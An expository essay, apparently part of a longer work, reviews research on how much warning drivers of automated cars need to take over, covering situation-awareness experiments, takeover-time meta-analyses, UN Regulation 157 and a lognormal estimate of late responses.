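Airline pilots are supposed to follow commands from their collision avoidance system without working out the reason for them. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, uses signals from other aircraft's transponders to estimate whether two planes are on course to collide. If they are, a voice in the cockpit gives a command such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the planes would be closest. The crew should begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds and don't have to find the other aircraft first.

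Pilots should obey a command from TCAS, the aircraft's collision avoidance system, even if an air traffic controller contradicts it. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, TCAS commanded the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while a controller was instructing them to descend. They descended, as did the crew of a cargo plane, whose own TCAS had commanded a descent. The planes collided, killing 71 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS in such a conflict.

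Pilots can be required to obey TCAS because the problem it handles is so narrow. TCAS commands only vertical manoeuvres, and at cruising height there is usually empty air above and below. If both planes carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Airlines train pilots in the response, and the pilots are on duty in their seats when the command comes. They still need to know the exceptions, such as a stall warning, but they don't need to understand the surrounding traffic, because TCAS has already used its own traffic data to choose the manoeuvre.

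TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in aircraft, chooses a manoeuvre for the pilot to carry out, while a basic takeover request leaves that choice to the driver. It tells the driver to take control, but not whether to brake, steer left or carry on. Often the car makes the request because it can't work that out. The other vehicles also receive no matching instruction to move the opposite way.

A car could issue a command like those of TCAS, such as "Brake", or a message that explains the request. But when a car has enough evidence to command braking, it can usually brake by itself. In aviation, Airbus has similarly developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot.

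Drivers can often respond correctly to a cue without knowing what the surrounding traffic is doing. This looked like the best reply to premise 2, but it is weakened by the fact that when a simple cue is enough for a person, it is often enough for a machine too. As manufacturers automate those responses, the remaining takeovers will tend to require more understanding. Bainbridge observed a similar pattern in control rooms.

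The exception is a cue that the driver can see but the car can't detect. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical takeovers in which a car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the video showed that vehicle, but the recorded signals omitted it, registered it late or were inconsistent with it. The recordings don't show why, or what the manufacturer's own software had detected. But if some of these cars had missed the vehicle, a driver who was looking ahead could have made up for it just by braking for something that was getting bigger, without following everything else on the road.

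Premise 2 therefore fails for takeovers in which the driver can safely stay in lane and slow down, or take the wheel and carry on. When the driver has to change lanes or judge what someone else is about to do, the premise holds in the sense that the driver needs a picture of the traffic, but that picture only has to cover the next manoeuvre. At the road works, the driver needs to know about the lorry, the fast car and the gap, and can ignore the other forty vehicles that the software may be tracking.

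## How long it takes to rebuild a picture of the traffic

Premise 3 of the duplication argument is that a driver who starts looking only when the need arises can't work out what is happening and what to do within the time budget. At the road works, the driver has well under ten seconds for this, because moving over also takes time. Researchers can measure how long people take to understand traffic, separately from how long they take to act, by showing them traffic for a fixed number of seconds and then checking what they took in.

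### Placing cars from memory

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested 34 licensed drivers aged 20 to 31. Each watched 24 animated clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The clips showed the view from the middle lane of a three-lane motorway at about 100 km/h, including the mirrors, with four or six other cars nearby. After each clip, participants placed cars on a plan of the road where they remembered them and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. For each scene, half the participants saw a longer version and half saw a shorter version that ended at the same moment, so the longer clips didn't end with easier traffic.

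People learned some things much faster than others.

| What participants had to reproduce | Viewing time after which they stopped improving significantly |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | 7 seconds |
| Where the cars were | 12 seconds |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | Still improving between 12 and 20 seconds |

The statistical test was strict and the group was small, so people may have kept improving slightly after these times. But the order makes sense. There are only three lanes, so people can tell at a glance which one a car is in. Speed takes longer because people have to find a car first and then watch how its position changes. The eye-tracking data fit this account. Between two and four seconds into a clip, participants looked about equally at the road and the mirrors, and later they looked at the mirrors less often.

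This order is awkward for the driver at the road works, who could know about the lorry within three seconds but also has to judge the speed of the car approaching from behind. However, the speeds of the other cars in these clips differed from the participant's by at most 9 km/h. Such small differences are hard to see, and they matter less because a car that is 9 km/h faster gains only 2.5 metres a second. A difference of 40 km/h should be much easier to see.

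The task also left out much of what makes a takeover hard. Participants had no secondary task, and they were already looking at the screen when each clip began. They knew a memory test was coming, and they didn't have to decide anything or drive. The road was straight, and no car changed lane or speed. The participants came from an engineering university, where people tend to have better spatial skills than average. For reasons like these, Lu and colleagues thought their results might underestimate the time drivers need.

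Other features of the task could have made people look slower than they are. Participants had to place every car, including distant ones that would not affect the next manoeuvre, and they may have forgotten some positions while moving the sliders.

Participants' sense of whether they had seen enough was a poor guide to how well they did. Those who said they had too little time, or found the task difficult, did not do significantly worse than the others. A driver who feels ready to take over may therefore not be ready. The researchers declined to recommend a single warning time for all takeovers because the results varied so much between traffic scenes.

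### A formula for growing awareness

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, turned these results into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

S(t) = A · r · (1 − e^(−B · r · t))

S is the driver's awareness t seconds after the warning. The ratio r is the greatest visual effort the driver can make divided by the effort the scene requires. A and B are constants estimated from data. Awareness grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off at A · r. In busier traffic r is smaller, so the driver learns more slowly and ends up with a less complete picture.

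To check the formula, the researchers went back to the clips and used the error in the number of cars that people placed, as a share of the true number. For six cars, the curve that fitted best was:

error(t) = 0.1475 · e^(−0.328t) + 0.072

After five seconds, the first term is 0.1475 × 0.194, or about 0.029, so the error is about 10%. With six cars, that is an average miscount of 0.6 of a car. After one second, the error is about 18%, or just over one car. The curve never falls below 7%, however long people watch, so five seconds of watching removes about four-fifths of the error that watching can remove. With four cars, the error after five seconds is only about 2%.

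If these figures held on the road, a driver with a ten-second time budget could count the nearby cars fairly well in about five seconds. But counting cars is among the easiest parts of situation awareness, and the formula has not been fitted to judgments of speed, which were still improving after 12 seconds.

The data support a curve that rises fast and then flattens, but they also give little support to this particular formula. Each curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only six viewing times, all from the same experiment. According to the formula, the ratio r controls both how fast awareness grows and where it levels off, so extra traffic should reduce both by the same factor. In the separate curves for four and six cars, the two extra cars cut the rate of learning by a factor of 2.5 but the total drop in error by a factor of only 1.8. Lu and colleagues wrote that the formula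 needed further verification.

### When a stopped car blocks the lane

Nothing dangerous happened in the 2017 clips. Danger might help people take in a scene by making the positions of the cars meaningful. Expert chess players, for example, remember positions from real games better than random ones. Danger might also hold people's gaze so that they miss everything else, as witnesses to a robbery may remember the gun but not the face.

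In *Take over!* (2020), Lu, Happee and de Winter showed 28 clips to 32 students, most of them men in their twenties. In 16 of the clips, the car ahead braked to a halt, and the clip ended with the viewer's car about 20 metres behind it, too close for braking alone to prevent a crash at 100 km/h. After each clip, participants chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene.

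In clips of three seconds or more, a stopped car ahead made no significant difference to how accurately people rebuilt the scene, although they rated the clips with a stopped car as far more dangerous. In one-second clips, people placed the other cars less accurately when there was a stopped car ahead. Only 10% of them were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end of those clips, compared with 48% when there was no stopped car. So fixating on the danger seems to be a problem mainly for drivers who have almost no time.

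In the dangerous clips of three to nine seconds, participants chose the right action 75% to 80% of the time. Longer clips didn't significantly improve this, but that is weak evidence that time doesn't help, because the cars blocking the neighbouring lanes often became a problem only at the end of the clip. Most of the mistakes were cautious. The most common was to brake when they should have steered, which would have softened the crash without avoiding it. In scenes where at least one neighbouring lane was blocked, only 16 of the 376 answers across all clip lengths were to steer into a blocked lane.

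The study also casts doubt on the idea that drivers need 20 seconds to judge speeds. This time, the other cars in the ordinary clips travelled at the participant's speed or differed from it by 20 km/h. Errors in judging speed decreased as viewing time rose from one to three seconds, then barely changed up to nine. This suggests that judgements improved slowly in the 2017 study partly because the speed differences were small. In the clips with a stopped car, where cars in the neighbouring lanes were speeding up or slowing down, participants' speed judgements still improved between six and nine seconds.

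### Hazards that have not appeared yet

A stopped car in the lane is easy to see, but drivers have to anticipate a latent hazard from clues, such as a parked van that might be hiding a pedestrian. A driver who looks at the right place in time has usually predicted what might happen there, so experiments with latent hazards come closer than the clips to testing the highest level of situation awareness.

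Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) compared five groups of drivers in a simulator in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*. One group drove manually throughout. The other four did a task inside the car for more than a minute, were told not to look at the road, and then had to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Drivers' eye movements showed whether they had noticed the hazard. The manual group detected nearly 40% more hazards than the group given 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues' account of the experiment, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as the manual group.

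A group driving manually is a better standard than a perfect picture of the traffic, because manual drivers miss hazards too. By that standard, premise 3 holds for a 4-second warning but not for an 8-second one, at least for the hazards in this simulator.

In another simulator study, by Vlakveld and colleagues, fifty people played a game on a tablet while the car drove. The car requested a takeover either 4 or 6 seconds before they had to drive. On a route with eight latent hazards, drivers given 4 seconds looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47%. The study had no group that drove manually, so it is unclear how many hazards drivers would have missed anyway.

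In *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness*, Tan and Zhang (2022) point out that 8 seconds was enough for latent hazards that stayed still, but some of the hazards in the study by Vlakveld and colleagues moved. Tan and Zhang suggest that drivers may need longer than 8 seconds for moving hazards. This fits the clip experiments, in which people generally located cars sooner than they judged the cars' speeds.

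### What drivers do with a longer warning

When a takeover is predictable, the car can give much more than ten seconds' notice. Tan and Zhang tested warnings given 6 to 60 seconds before a motorway exit. Thirty people played a number puzzle on their phones until a spoken message told them to take over, then watched a video of the road on their own computers. They pressed the spacebar when they felt able to leave the motorway safely. The video froze, and they answered 12 questions about two cars ahead, their own speed and their own indicator.

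With warnings of 6 to 14 seconds, drivers answered 57% to 69% of the questions correctly on average. The best score was 84%, with a 16-second warning. Average scores were 72% to 78% with warnings of 18 to 45 seconds, then fell to 67% with 60 seconds. Tan and Zhang concluded that awareness levelled off with warnings of 16 to 30 seconds.

This is longer than the 7 to 12 seconds that people needed to rebuild the layout in the clips, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The length of a clip fixed how long the viewer could look, whereas these drivers decided for themselves when to stop playing and when to take over. The spoken message also lasted about six seconds, so drivers with the shortest warning had to look while they were still listening. People took over later when the warning was longer, but some took over early without having understood enough. A 60-second warning therefore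 doesn't guarantee that a driver will watch the road for 60 seconds.

Correct answers about what was there rose from 60% with a 6-second warning to 80% with 60 seconds, while correct answers about what would happen next barely changed, from 67% to 66%. The researchers varied the exits along with the warning times, so some of the differences in scores may come from easier or harder scenes. None of the questions dealt with traffic behind the car, which matters most when a lane closes.

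### Whether a better picture makes a better takeover

Premise 1 depends on drivers acting better when they understand more. The 2020 clips only partly support this. Participants often made the correct choice though they couldn't say where the relevant car had been. Of those who correctly steered right to avoid a car in the left lane, 31% did not place any car nearby in that lane afterwards. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have decided by instinct, or recognised the danger without knowing where to put it on the plan. They also suggest a habit of overtaking on the left, but this can't explain much, because when both lanes were free people chose the right 59 times and the left 33 times.

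Participants who judged the cars' speeds more accurately made better decisions, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. Those who were more accurate about the number of cars or their positions did not. Speed, the part of the picture that takes longest to build, may therefore matter most to the decision. However, the study had only 32 participants, so this finding is tentative and needs further research.

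Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used a simulator to compare situation awareness with spare capacity, which is what drivers can manage minus what the situation demands of them. A driver can know exactly where a lorry is and still steer badly because the situation demands too much of them.

In the experiment, 57 drivers each went through nine takeovers on a two-lane motorway, with no traffic, light traffic or denser traffic. While the car drove, they did a memory task that required them to spot when a moving box returned to an earlier position. The car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have reached a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes. After each takeover, drivers rated their own awareness, their ability to cope and the difficulty of the task. The researchers also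 used eye tracking to measure awareness and spare capacity.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 466 of the takeovers to predict how each one went, using the driver's age, experience, driving style and similar traits. They then added the measures of either awareness or spare capacity to see which reduced the prediction error more.

| What the model predicted | Reduction in error from adding awareness | Reduction in error from adding spare capacity |
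|---|---|---|
| Time to look back at the road | 10% | Not significant |
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9% | Not significant |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Largest steering angle | Not significant | 10% |
| Hardest acceleration | Not significant | 14% |
| Hardest braking | Not significant | 13% |
| Closest approach to a collision, in seconds | Not significant | Not significant |

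Awareness helped predict drivers' quick first responses, but spare capacity better predicted when they acted deliberately and how smoothly they did so. Adding awareness to a model that already included measures of spare capacity did not significantly improve its predictions of takeover time or smoothness. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results. For example, Jia, Huang and Du found in 2024 that drivers with higher awareness did not necessarily take over faster or better.

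Premise 1 would be doubtful if understanding the traffic made little difference to the takeover, but Liang and colleagues did not test whether drivers had understood the traffic correctly. They measured awareness by drivers' ratings of themselves and by where drivers looked, and one of the most important measures was how alert drivers said they had been before the request. A driver could score well without knowing there was a car alongside. Lu and colleagues tested understanding more directly by having participants put the cars in the right places.

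The result for spare capacity is also open to doubt. After the takeover, drivers rated how well they had been able to cope, so someone who had just braked hard may have taken that as a sign that the task was difficult. The model did not account for the amount of traffic in each takeover. Busier traffic could have made drivers check their mirrors more, feel less able to cope and steer more sharply, so the measures of spare capacity may partly reflect the effect of traffic.

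Smoothness is also an imperfect measure of safety, since drivers sometimes need to brake hard. How close the driver came to a collision is a more direct measure, and neither awareness nor spare capacity significantly improved the model's predictions of it.

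## Whether the warning time covers drivers' response times

Within the time budget, a driver has to understand the traffic, put down whatever they are holding, reach for the wheel, act, and finish the manoeuvre. Researchers have studied how quickly drivers act far more often than how quickly they understand, mostly by measuring takeover time. Premise 3 could still hold even if takeover times are usually much shorter than the warnings cars give, because drivers can act before they understand the situation, and the slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average one.

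### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The researchers extracted 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

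The standard deviation measures how much the averages differ from one set of conditions to another, not how much drivers differ from each other. If half the drivers in a group took one second and the other half took five, the analysis would include only the group's average of three seconds.

Zhang and colleagues looked for correlations across all the studies, compared pairs of conditions within the same study, and fitted a statistical model that combined both approaches. The comparisons within studies are the best evidence of cause and effect, because the two conditions differed in little besides the factor being tested.

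| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no task | +1.19 s |
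| Request with sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s |

The last three rows rest on five or fewer studies each.

Holding something slowed drivers' responses much more than looking at something did. Zhang and colleagues point to an experiment in which drivers needed longer to move their arms to the controls than to notice and understand the request. Someone watching a film on the car's own display might therefore take about 0.3 seconds longer to respond, while someone watching it on a phone might take more than a second longer.

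Drivers take over faster with practice, which suggests the overall average is too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same drivers went through more than one condition, so many of the measured takeovers weren't their first. A car owner might go weeks between requests and respond more like a beginner each time.

In the combined model, a typical driver at Level 3 or above took 2.15 seconds to respond to an urgent request with sound. This driver was doing a visual task with their hands free and didn't have to allow for other traffic. A handheld device raised the estimate to 2.71 seconds, and other traffic raised it to 2.58. The model multiplies these effects, so both together would give about 3.25 seconds. The model doesn't account for practice, so a driver could take even longer to respond to a first request.

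If the same driver had been supervising a Level 2 system, the estimated takeover time would have been 1.62 seconds. By this measure, a driver who has to watch the road takes over only about half a second sooner, which is a small benefit for the continuous effort that supervising requires, according to the duplication argument. But takeover time doesn't measure whether the supervising driver also makes a better decision.

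Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make response times vary more. Across 397 sets of conditions, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time had a correlation of 0.82. For example, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds, while drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. A distraction that adds one second to the average may therefore add several seconds for the slowest drivers.

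Some drivers in these experiments never responded. They had no takeover time to include in the averages, so the averages make drivers as a whole look quicker than they were.

### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Takeover time isn't a fixed reaction time. A 2026 review by Liang and colleagues lists several experiments that tested more than one time budget, six of which reported the mean takeover time for each budget.

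| Speed | Time budgets tested | Mean takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

In four of the six, drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, but they used only a small part of the extra time. At 60 km/h, the longest time budget was five times the shortest, but drivers took only about 1.5 times as long to take over.

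Zhang and colleagues explain this with the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver who has ten seconds can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the pedals, while a driver three seconds from a stopped lorry has to skip those steps. Another reason is that a crash ends the trial, so researchers cannot record a five-second takeover time when the time budget is three seconds.

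Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. The slowest driver may have needed less time, since there was no reason to hurry. A quick response to an urgent request also doesn't show that the driver was ready. Takeover time averages about 3 seconds, but viewers of traffic clips kept getting better at placing the cars for several seconds after that. Many drivers therefore probably start to act before they fully understand the traffic around them.

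The 120 km/h experiment in the table shows why a longer warning can still help. This 2013 study by Gold and colleagues is separate from their study of the person beside the motorway. With a 5-second warning, the average driver acted after 2.10 seconds and had 2.90 seconds left. With a 7-second warning, the average driver acted later but had 4.11 seconds left. Drivers used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting, which left the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre.

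If the car held its speed until then, it would be 97 metres from the obstacle with the shorter time budget and 137 metres away with the longer one. Stopping within 97 metres would require steady braking at 5.7 metres per second squared, compared with 4.1 for 137 metres. A takeover can therefore be gentler even when the driver responds more slowly, and a fast response may indicate a difficult takeover. Zhang and colleagues note that several experiments with short time budgets or high mental workload found quick responses combined with severe braking or steering.

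### After the driver touches the wheel

A driver with both hands on the wheel may still be unable to steer well. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to stabilise their steering. This is several times longer than the usual time budgets, but unstable steering isn't necessarily dangerous. Wandering slightly within an empty lane for half a minute is probably fine, but it matters much more at road works, where the driver may be between a row of cones and a lorry.

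The manoeuvre can also take longer than the response. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 drivers in simulated takeovers. In some, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there. In others, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Drivers took about 15 seconds on average with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the vehicle, measured from their first input until they had stopped short of the hazard, changed lanes or passed it. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, and their speed varied more.

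These times depend on how far away the hazard was and how gently drivers chose to slow down, so they are not the minimum that drivers need. A pedestrian who is still moving also gives drivers a reason to wait. But the difference of more than six seconds between two hazards is larger than any effect of distraction in the table from the 129 studies.

Azimi and colleagues also had drivers hold a conversation or do a demanding memory task before some of the takeovers. Neither significantly changed how long drivers took to clear the hazard. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that listening and mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect on takeover time. However, the conversation and the memory task left drivers' eyes and hands free, so the result doesn't extend to reading or typing. The memory task also may not have been as demanding as the researchers intended, since drivers rated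 the takeovers after it as less mentally demanding than those after no task.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, and these can conflict. Some researchers consider a takeover successful if the driver stays many seconds away from a collision throughout. Others point out that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and can be a problem for the car behind.

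### How much warning researchers recommend

Liang and colleagues tabulate experiments in which the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In a 2015 review, Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In a 2017 review, Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds seemed adequate.

Liang and colleagues suggest working out the budget for each takeover separately, as:

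time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time the driver needs after starting to act, plus an allowance for errors in the predicted takeover time. A car might predict a longer takeover time for a driver holding a phone and warn that driver earlier. Liang and colleagues subtracted the observed takeover times from the recommended budgets and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. By this estimate, drivers need most of the warning for what they do after their first input.

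This estimate is only as reliable as the recommendations it is based on, and those depend heavily on which budgets each team tested. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or more. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can't show that 7 is enough, even if drivers do better with it. One study in the review tested the buffer more directly, comparing 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions down to the rate its researchers had set as acceptable.

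Liang and colleagues argue that outcomes improve as the warning time grows, then slowly get worse. Drivers who get a request long before they can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm. The reviewers based this curve on their reading of the literature and haven't fitted it to data. They also count comfort and efficiency as outcomes, so the decline with longer warnings doesn't necessarily mean more crashes.

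These recommendations come mainly from simulators, where drivers know they can't get hurt and may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged just 1.14 seconds. But manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained and watching the road, so these times are a poor guide to how fast a commuter watching a film would take over.

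### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules on the length of the warning. It covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

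When the car has to issue a takeover request, or transition demand, depends on the reason.

| Reason for the transition demand | When it must start |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event, such as road works, bad weather or missing lane markings | As soon as the car detects it |
| Failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | As soon as the car detects it |

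The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Under the regulation, the car must also immediately stop any film or game on its own display, but it can't stop one on a phone in the driver's hand. Within 4 seconds, the car must escalate the warning and, unless the car is stationary, include a vibration or similar physical signal. It keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane.

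If the driver still hasn't responded, the car must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. If the system or the vehicle fails severely, such as through a loss of power or a burst tyre, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

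At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres. A car that held its speed throughout the takeover request would therefore have to issue it at least 524 metres before a planned event.

The car can't give 10 seconds' warning of an unexpected hazard that is less than 10 seconds away. If a load falls off a lorry three seconds ahead, the car has to respond by itself. The United Nations rules require it to make an emergency manoeuvre, braking and if appropriate steering, whenever it could avoid a collision only by braking at 5 metres per second squared or more. It must also be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane, from any speed at which the system is allowed to operate.

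In many takeover experiments, the simulated car drives towards a crash and relies on the driver to avoid it. A car that meets the regulation should brake for the same obstacle if the driver doesn't respond. The experiments measure what drivers can do within a time budget, but they overstate the consequences of a late response in a car that detects the obstacle and brakes as it should. The regulation acknowledges that a system may not be able to avoid every collision.

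The regulation also requires more evidence of readiness than holding the wheel. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand, the system may switch off only if it confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead passes this check, as does looking at the rear-view mirrors. The driver can also take over by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down but the system keeps steering.

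These conditions can shorten the warning. A startled driver who grabs the wheel and stares at the cones could pass the check after two seconds and be driving manually before noticing the car behind. The system isn't allowed to fall back to ordinary lane centring then, although it can phase out its steering help gradually, and emergency braking must stay on. The 10 seconds therefore give less protection to drivers who respond too soon than to drivers who don't respond.

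### How many takeovers would come too late

An average takeover time of about 3 seconds is well within a 10-second warning, so the risk depends on how often drivers take much longer than average. To estimate roughly how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. In this distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, and the times themselves have a long tail of slow responses.

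The mean, the standard deviation and the lognormal shape are all assumptions. The mean is close to the average in the 129 studies. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues report in detail, the standard deviation within a group of drivers ranged from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds, so 1.5 seconds is plausible. Response times generally have a long tail on the slow side, but nobody has established that the tail follows a lognormal curve several seconds out. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fit their 520 averages better than a bell curve did, but individual drivers' response times may not follow the same curve.

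With mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithm of the takeover time has a variance σ² and a mean μ:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1.25) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 = 1.099 − 0.112 = 0.987

A takeover time of 7 seconds is then (ln 7 − 0.987) / 0.472 = 2.03 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, so about 2% of takeovers would take longer. A time of 10 seconds is 2.78 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.3% would take longer. These percentages change substantially if the mean or the spread changes.

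| Assumed mean | Assumed standard deviation | Longer than 7 s | Longer than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.5 s | 2% | 0.3% |
| 3 s | 2.5 s | 6% | 2.2% |
| 4 s | 2 s | 8% | 1.5% |
| 4 s | 2.5 s | 10% | 3.0% |

The bottom row might describe inexperienced drivers holding phones in traffic. Their average response time is only a second longer than in the top row, but they would miss a 10-second deadline about eleven times as often. Response times also tend to vary more in slower groups.

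The table also understates how many drivers would be late, because it counts anyone who begins to act before the deadline as on time. If a driver needs 4 seconds to complete the manoeuvre, they have to start within 6 seconds to meet a 10-second deadline. About 4% would start too late under the original assumptions, and about 16% under those in the bottom row. A 7-second deadline would leave only 3 seconds to respond, and about 41% would start too late even under the original assumptions.

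So if the test is whether the driver can respond in time, premise 3 is false for most takeovers with 10 seconds' warning. It remains true for a minority that could be well under 1% or more than 10%. At the low end, if a car issued one request a week, a 0.3% chance of taking longer than 10 seconds would mean one such response about every seven years, or about 270 a week across a fleet of 100,000 cars.

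Experiments of the usual size are too small to measure how rarely drivers take longer than 10 seconds to respond. A study with 40 drivers and six takeovers each has only 240 responses. Even if the 0.3% figure for such slow responses were exactly right, a study of that size would quite often record none. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time budget for all situations.

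They give the example of a sleeping driver. Under the original assumptions, only one takeover in 100,000 would last longer than about 20 seconds. A sleeping driver could easily take longer or not respond at all, and no adjustment to the mean of the curve would account for them. UN Regulation 157 addresses this by requiring the car to look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the car hasn't confirmed at least two signs within 30 seconds, it must give a warning, and if the driver doesn't react, it must issue a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. A driver who dozes off on a clear road should therefore get a transition demand within about 45 seconds, even if the car could have carried on without them.

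## Whether the car can pass on what it knows

The main reply to premise 2 of the duplication argument is that the car has already done much of the driver's work and could pass on the result. If a display at the road works marked the left lane as blocked, for example, the driver wouldn't have to work this out from the mirrors. How much this helps depends on what the car passes on, how early, and whether the driver can take it in while reaching for the wheel.

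### Norman's case for better feedback

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed accidents in aircraft and factories on machines that correct for a growing problem without alerting anyone, not on automation itself. In 1985, for example, an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, pulling the plane to the right. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

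Norman asked what would have happened if a first officer had been flying by hand. The first officer would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction, and the captain could have started looking for the cause while the plane was still stable. The captain isn't flying in either case, so the remark makes the difference. If Norman was right, a supervisor can stay informed without repeating the work, as long as whoever does the work talks about it.

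This was a thought experiment, but Norman also described a real flight on which the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading and the crew then found a large leak. The autopilot had been turning the control wheel to compensate for the lopsided weight, but neither pilot noticed the wheel in front of them until the engineer spoke. Norman later took part in an informal simulator replay of the leak, and the engineer there also missed the wheel, even though he had read the accident report.

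The machine therefore has to draw people's attention to information when it matters, as well as display it, so it must detect when its own corrections have become unusual. Norman thought that any competent programmer could arrange this for a known fault, but that nobody knew how to do it for faults in general. He therefore proposed to solve the problems of automation by making it more capable. This weakens his proposal as a reply to premise 2, because a car often requests a takeover when it has reached the limit of its capabilities.

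Bainbridge set a stricter condition, that if a person must check a machine's decisions, the machine has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow. A driver taking over needs a few results from the car, such as which lane is free, but isn't checking its past decisions. Unless the driver has reason to doubt a result, the car's methods matter less here, because the driver can use the results without knowing how the software reached them. The rate still matters a great deal, because a driver can't read or hear very much in ten seconds.

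### Giving a reason for the request

*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested spoken reasons for takeover requests on 23 people aged 21 to 29. Participants played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards road works, where another vehicle was behaving dangerously. Each person tried four versions of the request and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

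| Version | 30 seconds before the road works | 15 seconds before | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 |
| Reason | Nothing | Beep, then the reason | 2.83 |
| Early notice | Notice that a request is coming | Beep | 1.87 |
| Early notice and reason | Notice and reason | Beep | 1.70 |

People significantly preferred both versions with an early notice to the beep alone. Adding a reason to the early notice made no significant difference to their rankings, and a reason after the beep did not rank significantly higher than the beep alone. One participant forgot to take over because the explanation was distracting.

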